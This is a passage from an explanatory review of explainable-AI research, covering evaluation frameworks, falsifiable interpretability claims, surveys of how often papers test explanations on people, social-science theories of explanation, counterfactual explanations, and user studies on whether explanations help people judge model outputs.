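If two factors are enough, the middle row must be a mixture of the other two. The known cells fit a mixture of 80% bedside and 20% biology, so the missing value should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. In the factorisation, spotting abusive posts also resembles bedside work, perhaps because both involve quick decisions about single cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the same pair of tasks to make this point.

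The calculation produces factors without labels, so researchers would have to guess what they mean and test the guesses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest some candidates. Tasks may differ in whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model, what is missing from the problem, how much is missing, the time available, and the user's expertise. Methods may differ in their basic units of explanation (raw features, broader concepts or example cases), the number of units, how the units combine, and how uncertainty is presented. Researchers could vary these one at a time in inexpensive experiments with lay people.

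Filling the matrix would be expensive, since each cell needs a trial in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of problems linked to experts whom researchers could pay to take part. Nine years later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, still listed finding the field's equivalent of ImageNet, a common benchmark for measuring progress, as an open problem.

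### Claims that an experiment could refute

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that for many claims about neural networks, no result could show the claim to be false. They blame vague hypotheses, attractive pictures that produce a feeling of understanding, too little measurement, and too few controlled experiments on people. They advise researchers to "question their 'wow'".

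They show how to improve a claim step by step, using neurons that respond to one particular feature, such as curves:

- *Very weak*: such neurons are the "foundation" of how the network functions. No experiment can refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- *Weak*: if selectivity for features is important, we should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but finding the neurons wouldn't show that the network relies on them.
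- *Average*: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- *Strong*: switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead spreads its response to curves over many neurons, removing that combined pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

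The strong version of a testable claim names two rival explanations and a result that would favour each. Experiments had already undermined weaker claims. One research group found a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, but another group later switched it off with minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos themselves had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that favour particular classes. They found that such neurons were largely unnecessary and that discouraging them sometimes improved performance. Their other example of misleading intuition is saliency maps, and they want more experiments like the randomization tests done on those maps.

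Falsifiability and the three levels of evaluation address different problems. An experiment with doctors can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it describes the model correctly, and switching off neurons can support an explanation that no doctor would understand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to newer research, including mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations. It finds that these researchers more often state hypotheses that results could refute, though only weakly to moderately so. It also finds that they still lack stable units to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

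### Did the field comply?

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers published at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a user study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose co-authors include Rudin, looked at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They describe the period as 2023–2024, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", and then had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which papers were mainly about explaining models. That left 617 papers, about which Gemini answered 20 yes-or-no questions:

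- 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution.
- 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.
- 11% claimed to include a user study.
- 56% claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations.

To check Gemini, the researchers drew 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22 of the 25 (88%). This is a small check on some 12,000 answers, and by the usual statistical formula the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The reported share of papers with user studies also depends on which answers are wrong. If Gemini wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, the reported share would be about 12% even if no paper had one. That is an extreme case, since a user study is fairly easy to recognise. The share was similar at every conference, between 9% and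 11%, but a consistent error would produce the same agreement.

Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that Gemini recorded what papers claim and did not judge their merit, so the 56% does not measure the quality of the faithfulness tests. Many of the 617 papers also needed no user study by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard that the type of evaluation should match the claim. About a fifth were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals from their criticism when its main aim is scientific understanding.

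Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research publications. They then narrowed the search to terms that suggest tests on people, which left 253 papers. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people in some form. That is 54% of the relevant papers they read, but only 0.7% of the 18,254.

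| Count | Papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | about 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference, 2025 | 19% and 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in Scopus, about a decade | 0.7% |

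Much of the gap comes from Suh and colleagues' search terms. They read only papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". The large group covered any paper whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase like "explainable AI", so it can include papers that only apply an existing explainer to new data.

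Other reviews confirm that the search missed many papers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in medicine alone. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyses 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Still, 607 would be only about 3% of the 18,254. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise their figure only to 7%.

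The drop from 20% to 11% may not be a real decline in user testing, because Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method and covered more kinds of conference. The rate in the 2025 vision and language papers is also close to the older level. The counts therefore don't show that user testing has become rarer, nor do they suggest that it has become common since 2017.

Existing studies are often weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some studies had only two or three experts, and many used students in place of the intended users, such as pilots or doctors. Many did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously defective alternative. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lacked features such as a comparison with a baseline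 or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no real information. Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether the content of an explanation helped or people simply liked having one.

Proxies have a similar weakness. Löfström and colleagues found eleven groups of criteria in use, often with several names for the same idea, and no agreed threshold for a good enough score. Researchers can therefore say that one method scores better than another, but not that either is acceptable. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* complains that evaluation has come to mean testing explanations against every criterion that ignores the task. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating each proxy as a hypothesis. Before researchers rely on stability, for example, they should show that more stable explanations help people do better at a specific task. Doshi-Velez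 and Kim asked for this link between levels.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that methods can come first and foundations later, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions kept improving, and that explainable AI has none. Their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods does offer some evidence that the methods are useful. About 44% said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. But the same share, 44%, said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and about 24% hadn't checked correctness at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that in earlier work practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

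## What makes an explanation good for a person?

Tests on users can show which of two explanations works better, but they don't tell a developer what to put in one. Tim Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most developers were following their own intuitions, although philosophers and psychologists had studied for decades how people explain things to one another. He surveyed more than 250 of their publications and drew four main conclusions for AI:

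- Explanations are *contrastive*: people ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- Explanations are *selected*: people expect one or two causes, not all of them.
- Causes matter more than probabilities: a statistic on its own rarely satisfies anyone.
- Explanations are *social*: a person who explains something takes account of what the listener already knows.

The paper, first released as a preprint in 2017, focuses on everyday explanations of particular events, such as a refused loan. Most of the experiments it discusses are about illnesses, accidents and other people's behaviour, so they are only suggestive evidence of what might work for AI.

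### A scan of one reading list

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, tried to measure how much the field had drawn on this research. They compared explainable AI to an asylum run by its inmates, borrowing the image from a book in which Alan Cooper complains that programmers design software for themselves. They argued that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to decide what counts as a good explanation for everyone else.

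They started with the 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, to which members of the field had contributed suggestions. They excluded a survey of psychological research and five articles they judged off topic, which left 17. For each paper, they asked whether it cited research on how people explain things, backed by experiments on people, and whether its own evaluation used data from such experiments.

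| Question | Yes | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it cite behavioural research on explanation? | 5, of which one built its method on that research | 11 | 1 |
| Did its evaluation use data from people? | 4 | 10 | 3 |

(Miller and colleagues write that four papers cited such research, but their table adds up to five.) They call their count a "light scan" that is "merely illustrative", and 17 papers from one list aren't enough to estimate a percentage for the whole field. A score of zero also didn't mean that a paper was bad. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, cited none of this research but had run their own experiments on people, and Miller and colleagues praise the result. Later, larger counts also found few tests on people, so the scan probably didn't exaggerate how rare they were.

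### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Zachary Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) calls the event that happened the *fact* and the event that the questioner had in mind instead the *foil*. Suppose someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the window shut. It is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioner, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that. It also fails to explain why Mr Jones opened the window rather than Ms Smith, who was sitting closer.

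According to Lipton, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. This can be easier than giving a complete explanation. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A complete account of why it labelled a picture "spider" would cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. To explain why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle", one need only say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

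A fact and its foil often differ in many ways, and the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski found that people look for the abnormal difference. When someone asks why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" is a better answer than "oxygen in the atmosphere", because every shuttle launches into oxygen and most have sound seals. To test the role of contrast, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The participants who explained mentioned fewer features and concentrated on those that set the category apart.

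The lender's black box gave the refused loan applicant from the earlier example a 0.20 probability of repaying, compared with an average of 0.70. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.55, and her neighbour, who has missed as many payments but earns much more, scored 0.58.

| What she asks | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular: she gets SHAP's list | Missed payments −0.30, income −0.20 |
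| Why was I refused, when people on my income usually get a loan? | Because of your missed payments. With a typical payment record you would have scored 0.60. |
| Why was I refused, when my neighbour got a loan? | Because your income is lower. You have both missed the same number of payments. |

The list of scores is the same whatever she wants to know, while each contrastive answer gives a single cause that depends on the foil.

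People often ask only "Why was I refused?" and leave the foil unstated. Lipton showed that reading this as "refused rather than not refused" doesn't help, since a full answer would have to list every cause. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil. For example, a program that flags a patient for glaucoma could compare her with typical people who don't have it.

Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people also ask about plain facts, usually because they are curious about how something fits into the world. In their view, a good answer to such a question traces an unbroken chain of causes. A regulator who asks how a lender's model works is probably asking this kind of question, and a one-line contrast won't satisfy her.

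### Choosing among the causes

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a short story in which Mr Jones dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. Hilton later mapped the chain of causes and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being Mr Jones's relatives and to complete a sentence that began "If only". People tended to change his route if the story said he had taken an unusual way home, and the time if it said he had left work early. People who took the perspective of the teenager's family more often changed what the teenager did.

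In other experiments in the survey, people also preferred to mentally undo recent events and controllable actions. Miller suggests that an explainer could prioritize features that record a deliberate act, because this may feel more intuitive. An explanation of a loan decision might then mention missed payments before age, even if age had counted for more in the model.

People explain behaviour in terms of the mind. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed a film of two triangles and a circle moving to viewers, who described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Bertram Malle's theory, which the survey calls the most complete of its kind, begins with whether people consider the behaviour intentional. For unintentional behaviour, such as falling over, they give causes. For intentional behaviour they usually give reasons, meaning beliefs and desires, as in "she went back into the house because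 she thought the key was there". They may also mention what influenced those reasons, such as personality or culture, or what made the action succeed.

Miller expects people to want explanations in the same terms from machines. This suits programs that plan towards a goal. If a program always picks the lowest-cost plan, "it minimises cost" describes it much as a personality trait describes a person. It suits a classifier less well, because a lender's black-box model may not have the opinion of an applicant that such an explanation attributes to it.

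### Simple explanations and likely ones

Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus. This looks like a preference for simplicity, but Tania Lombrozo pointed out that participants may have assumed all four conditions were equally common, which would make pregnancy alone far more likely than the other three together.

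Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which the simple explanation was sometimes less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one disease causes both of a patient's symptoms and affects one person in 1,000. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, and each affects one person in 20. If the two are independent, one person in 400 has both, so the pair is two and a half times as likely as the single disease. When she gave no figures on how common the diseases were, participants chose the single disease. When she did, the preference shrank but persisted, and the pair had to be much more likely before people chose it. The preference shrank again when she told them the probability of having both diseases, which suggests that part of the bias came from difficulty combining two probabilities.

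Statistics also make weak explanations. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. She wants to know why most students did badly, or better still, why she did. Miller sums this up as "probabilities probably don't matter", but his examples show only that a probability is a poor substitute for a cause. A doctor may still need to know how confident a model is.

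### Explaining as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining is a form of conversation and follows its rules. He took the rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the subject, and speak clearly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations to the listener. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to choose a cause they thought the other person didn't know about. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, show the same scores to an experienced loan officer and a first-time applicant.

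Extra information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Some participants also received irrelevant facts about him, and their predictions were less extreme in both cases. When the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, the effect disappeared. Participants had apparently assumed the facts were included for a reason. Readers of a long feature attribution could make the same mistake about the features at the bottom of the list.

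### Pleasing the user

These preferences support Zachary Lipton's worry that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may mislead them. Miller recognises that persuading people can conflict with telling them the true cause, but he sometimes favours persuasion. He writes that if the aim is to win trust or get people to act in some positive way, it may be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing".

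Selecting causes can be harmless. An explanation of the Challenger disaster can leave out oxygen because everyone knows the air contains it. But choosing one simple diagnosis over a more likely pair of diagnoses is a mistake. In the pneumonia project, a statement that the patient is young and has normal blood pressure would have been simple and easy to believe, but it would not have exposed the danger. A statement that asthma lowers a patient's risk would have exposed it, but would also have contradicted what doctors know. A developer who tuned an explainer to doctors' ratings could therefore end up removing asthma from the explanations. Later experiments with lawyers tested this kind of danger directly.

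The survey also contains evidence against tailoring explanations to please the user. Grice's rules forbid saying what you believe to be false, and Hilton treats truth as necessary, though not sufficient, for a good explanation. Kulesza and colleagues varied how a music recommender explained its choices. Explanations that covered all the causes, some of them incorrectly, improved people's understanding and seemed worth the effort, but reduced trust.

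One solution is to apply people's preferences only to causes that the model really used. Miller assumes that when a program explains its own decision, those causes are known for certain. This is reasonable for a rule-based program, but a post-hoc explainer such as LIME has to estimate the causes from outside the model, so it may select from causes that the model never used.

### Counterfactual explanations

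Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that produces something close to a contrastive answer. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. The foil is always the outcome the applicant wanted. She can use this explanation without understanding the model, and the lender can give it without publishing the model. Wachter and her colleagues hope such statements will help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains no legally binding right to an explanation, and they want organisations to provide counterfactuals whether or not the law requires it.

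To find a counterfactual, the computer searches for an altered version *x′* of the applicant's data *x* that gets the desired score *y′* from the model *f* and stays as close to *x* as possible:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is the penalty for missing the desired score, and *d* is the distance from the real applicant. In practice the program solves for *x′* repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance Wachter and colleagues suggest

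$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD<sub>*k*</sub>, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies from person to person. This makes a change cheap if the feature varies a lot, and it tends to produce answers that alter only a few features.

The explanation the applicant gets depends on how the lender measures distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would qualify with £15,000 more income or with two fewer missed payments, and that the lender divides each change by the typical variation in the data and reports the smaller result. If the typical variation is £10,000 for income and one for missed payments, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the lender will tell her about her income. If incomes typically vary by only £5,000, the income distance rises to 3, and the lender will tell her about her missed payments instead, even though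 neither she nor the model has changed.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a plain squared distance, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to 5.3, which is outside the expected range, while the exam score hardly moved. After they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the search again changed the race, but it barely changed the grade average, to 3.4, and raised the exam score to 33.4.

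The change of race is evidence that the network treats black students differently. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to be better at finding systematic bias. They also warn against relying on the method for photographs, where the smallest change that alters a network's answer is often barely visible and the result isn't a realistic image.

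Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person. In her example, an applicant learns that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. One applicant might be able to repay $1,000 next week, while another would find it easier to get a better-paid job. The database doesn't record which change is easier for each applicant, and it is hard to combine a black box's output with facts from outside the database.

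Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. This helps, but the lender still has to decide which few to show, and the applicant knows her circumstances better. If the lender used a short published points table, she could work out every option herself.

### Miller's change of mind

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) has lost confidence in the usual way of explaining a machine's advice to the person making the decision. He asks the reader to imagine two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three of more than 100 chose Bluster.

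He now describes contrastive explanation as a form of persuasion. It gives the evidence for the machine's recommendation and against the alternatives, but leaves out any reasons an alternative might be right. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives the evidence for and against each option the user considers and need not recommend any of them. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the evidence in favour is the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding, while the evidence against is its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour.

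He bases this on research into how experts make decisions. In Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller still holds that good explanations are contrastive, selected, interactive and causal, including when a tool presents evidence instead of a recommendation. His doubts are about systems that give a recommendation first. He admits that people who ignore a machine's recommendations may also ignore its evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. The vote for Prudence is therefore weak support, because people may like the idea of a careful friend and still prefer the quicker tool at work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that draws on his framework,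 repeats the warning about effort.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea on people. Participants who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject help when it was right. Since Miller is a co-author, the result still needs independent confirmation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) offers the approach as free software and demonstrates it on skin cancer images.

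Miller intends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions made by accountable people who have time to think. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale, which would include most consumer loans. The refused applicant also isn't choosing between hypotheses, because the lender has already decided. She wants to know why she was refused and what she can do about it, so a contrastive answer still suits her better.

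## Do explanations help people judge a model?

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation has to decide, case by case, whether to follow it. Supporters of explainable AI have long promised that explanations would help her accept the model's good outputs and override its mistakes. Three studies published between 2018 and 2020 tested this promise on people, and the results were mostly discouraging.

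### Pricing apartments with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) started with models that people can read directly, without post-hoc explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model.

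The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model that used these and six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. For each model, one group saw the weights (the "clear" version) and the other saw only the output. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers had built the two models to give the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so any difference between the groups with a model came almost entirely from how the model looked.

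After practising on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (a forward-simulation test), saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

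- *Simulating the model*: people who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best.
- *Following the model*: on the ten ordinary apartments, these people strayed from the model's price about as much as those who had the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better on average to copy the model.
- *Catching mistakes*: on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who had a black box.

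The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For this apartment, the four groups' estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts, and people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

The researchers wondered whether Manhattan prices had confused people from elsewhere, so they divided the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The results were much the same. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a suggestion:

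$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the participant's first estimate, *u*<sub>2</sub> is the revised one and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Participants gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model, the eight-feature black box and the same black box labeled "human expert". This time, however, people with clear models were no worse at catching the mistakes.

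Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspected two causes. A display full of numbers may have distracted people from the apartment itself, and people who had just simulated an inflated price may have anchored on it, meaning that they started from that number and adjusted too little. For the last experiment, with 800 participants, they dropped the simulation step and showed some people a message that pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with a clear model again did worse than people with a black-box model. With it, the difference was no longer significant. Because the harm appeared even when nobody had simulated a price, information overload seems the better explanation. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments also suggests overload, since people who saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model, following it and pricing ordinary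 apartments.

The version published in 2021 connects the traps to an old puzzle about prediction, the "broken leg problem". A model may be very good at predicting who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. People have good reason to override a model when they can see something relevant that it leaves out. In these experiments, a clear model seems to have made people less likely to notice such cases, although it might have been expected to help.

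The participants were lay people who priced apartments one at a time with a single kind of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they designed the traps themselves by reading the model's weights and seeing how much an extra bathroom raised its predicted price. The visible model therefore helped people find its fault if they had the time and training to study it as a whole, much as Caruana's curves helped experts find the asthma effect. It didn't help people who were busy with individual cases.

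### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a model that adds up one curve per feature, like the 2015 pneumonia model, and five used SHAP charts of a black box. All had a printed tutorial.

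The researchers had built in six problems like those data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38. They also split one employer, the federal government, into three categories with different names. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four noticed something wrong at age 38, and only one noticed the duplicated employer. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. One participant saw the jump and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

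Kaur and her colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the normal charts, and the others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanations as the other group and rated the model about as ready for use. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness highly. Few voiced any suspicion of the data, the model or the tool, although more experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

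Participants' comments suggest why. Several of the 11 people in the first study trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and some survey respondents used the charts to make up stories justifying the model's behaviour. One respondent wrote that it made sense for college education, full-time work and marriage to indicate a high income, even though the names on that respondent's charts were scrambled.

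Participants who used the curves read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, with less mental effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. This favours interpretable models over post-hoc explanation, but the two tools displayed different models of almost equal accuracy, and one co-author, Caruana, has long advocated such curves. The study shows that these users' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, but not that the tools made anyone's judgement worse, because it had no group without a tool.

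### Advice with reasons attached

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in nearly every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together.

| Task | People alone | People with explained advice | AI alone |
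|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

The last row comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh's work. When the AI is much better than the person, anything that persuades the person to agree with it will raise accuracy, whether or not they understand the reasons. Bansal and his colleagues asked whether explanations could produce what they call complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. That requires the person to catch at least some of the AI's mistakes.

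The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. On the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

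Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME scored as most important, or phrases that one of the researchers had picked out by hand. For the law questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences, adapted from a preparation book or written by the researchers. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also supported the answer it ranked second.

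On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which wasn't significantly different. On the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either did alone, and explanations again made no significant improvement. Explanations written by a person did no better than LIME's.

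The reason is that explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers call the second effect over-reliance. The two effects can cancel out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. With invented rates, for example, raising people's accuracy on the 42 from 95% to 97% adds 0.84 correct answers, and lowering it on the 8 from 55% to 45% removes 0.80. Their average score hardly changes, but they miss more of the AI's mistakes, which they were there to catch.

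For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on books, and Bansal and his colleagues suspect that participants learned from these to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave the case for the other answer only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

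All participants saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which may have encouraged them to lean on it. The researchers suggest showing it later, or having the AI argue against the user's choice, an idea close to Miller's evaluative AI. They measured only accuracy, although some participants said the highlighted words helped them read faster. They also warn that the results may not hold for experts such as doctors. The study is also a critical test of LIME by one of its inventors, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who was a co-author.

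### Where explanations did help

Later work has found benefits in some settings. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that in one, on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. It also estimated that, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, making full use of the explanations could improve people's accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, mostly by helping them use information that was already in the text. Bansal's participants came nowhere near these potential gains.

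Four differences seem to matter. One is the gap in skill between the user and the AI. In the studies in Bansal's table, including the one on fake reviews, people were much weaker than the AI, so they got more answers right when they agreed with it more often.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which, when the AI was right, people given explanations by example predicted income better than people with no AI help. This comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. Bansal's comparison is a much harder test for explanations to pass, because people always saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and only the explanation was added or left out.

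The same 2025 paper cites evidence that the kind of explanation matters. In a stock-trading task, Cau and colleagues found that when the AI was confident but wrong, people over-relied on it more if its explanations used similar examples than if they used features or rules. In a task on predicting reoffending, Wang and Yin found that a list of feature contributions helped users' understanding and trust more when they knew something about the subject. This fits the finding that Kaur's more experienced participants were harder to fool.

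Finally, finding faults in a model is a different task from deciding individual cases. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and colleagues in which people with an accurate idea of how a system behaves became better at debugging it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners as they used a new explanation tool. Most answered questions about the model successfully but struggled with background ideas such as how common each class was to begin with. The researchers concluded that even experienced users need a good tutorial. Ten interviews without a comparison group are weak evidence that the tool itself was the reason the practitioners succeeded. Most of Kaur's participants misread the charts even though they also had a tutorial.

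### What practitioners say about their own tools

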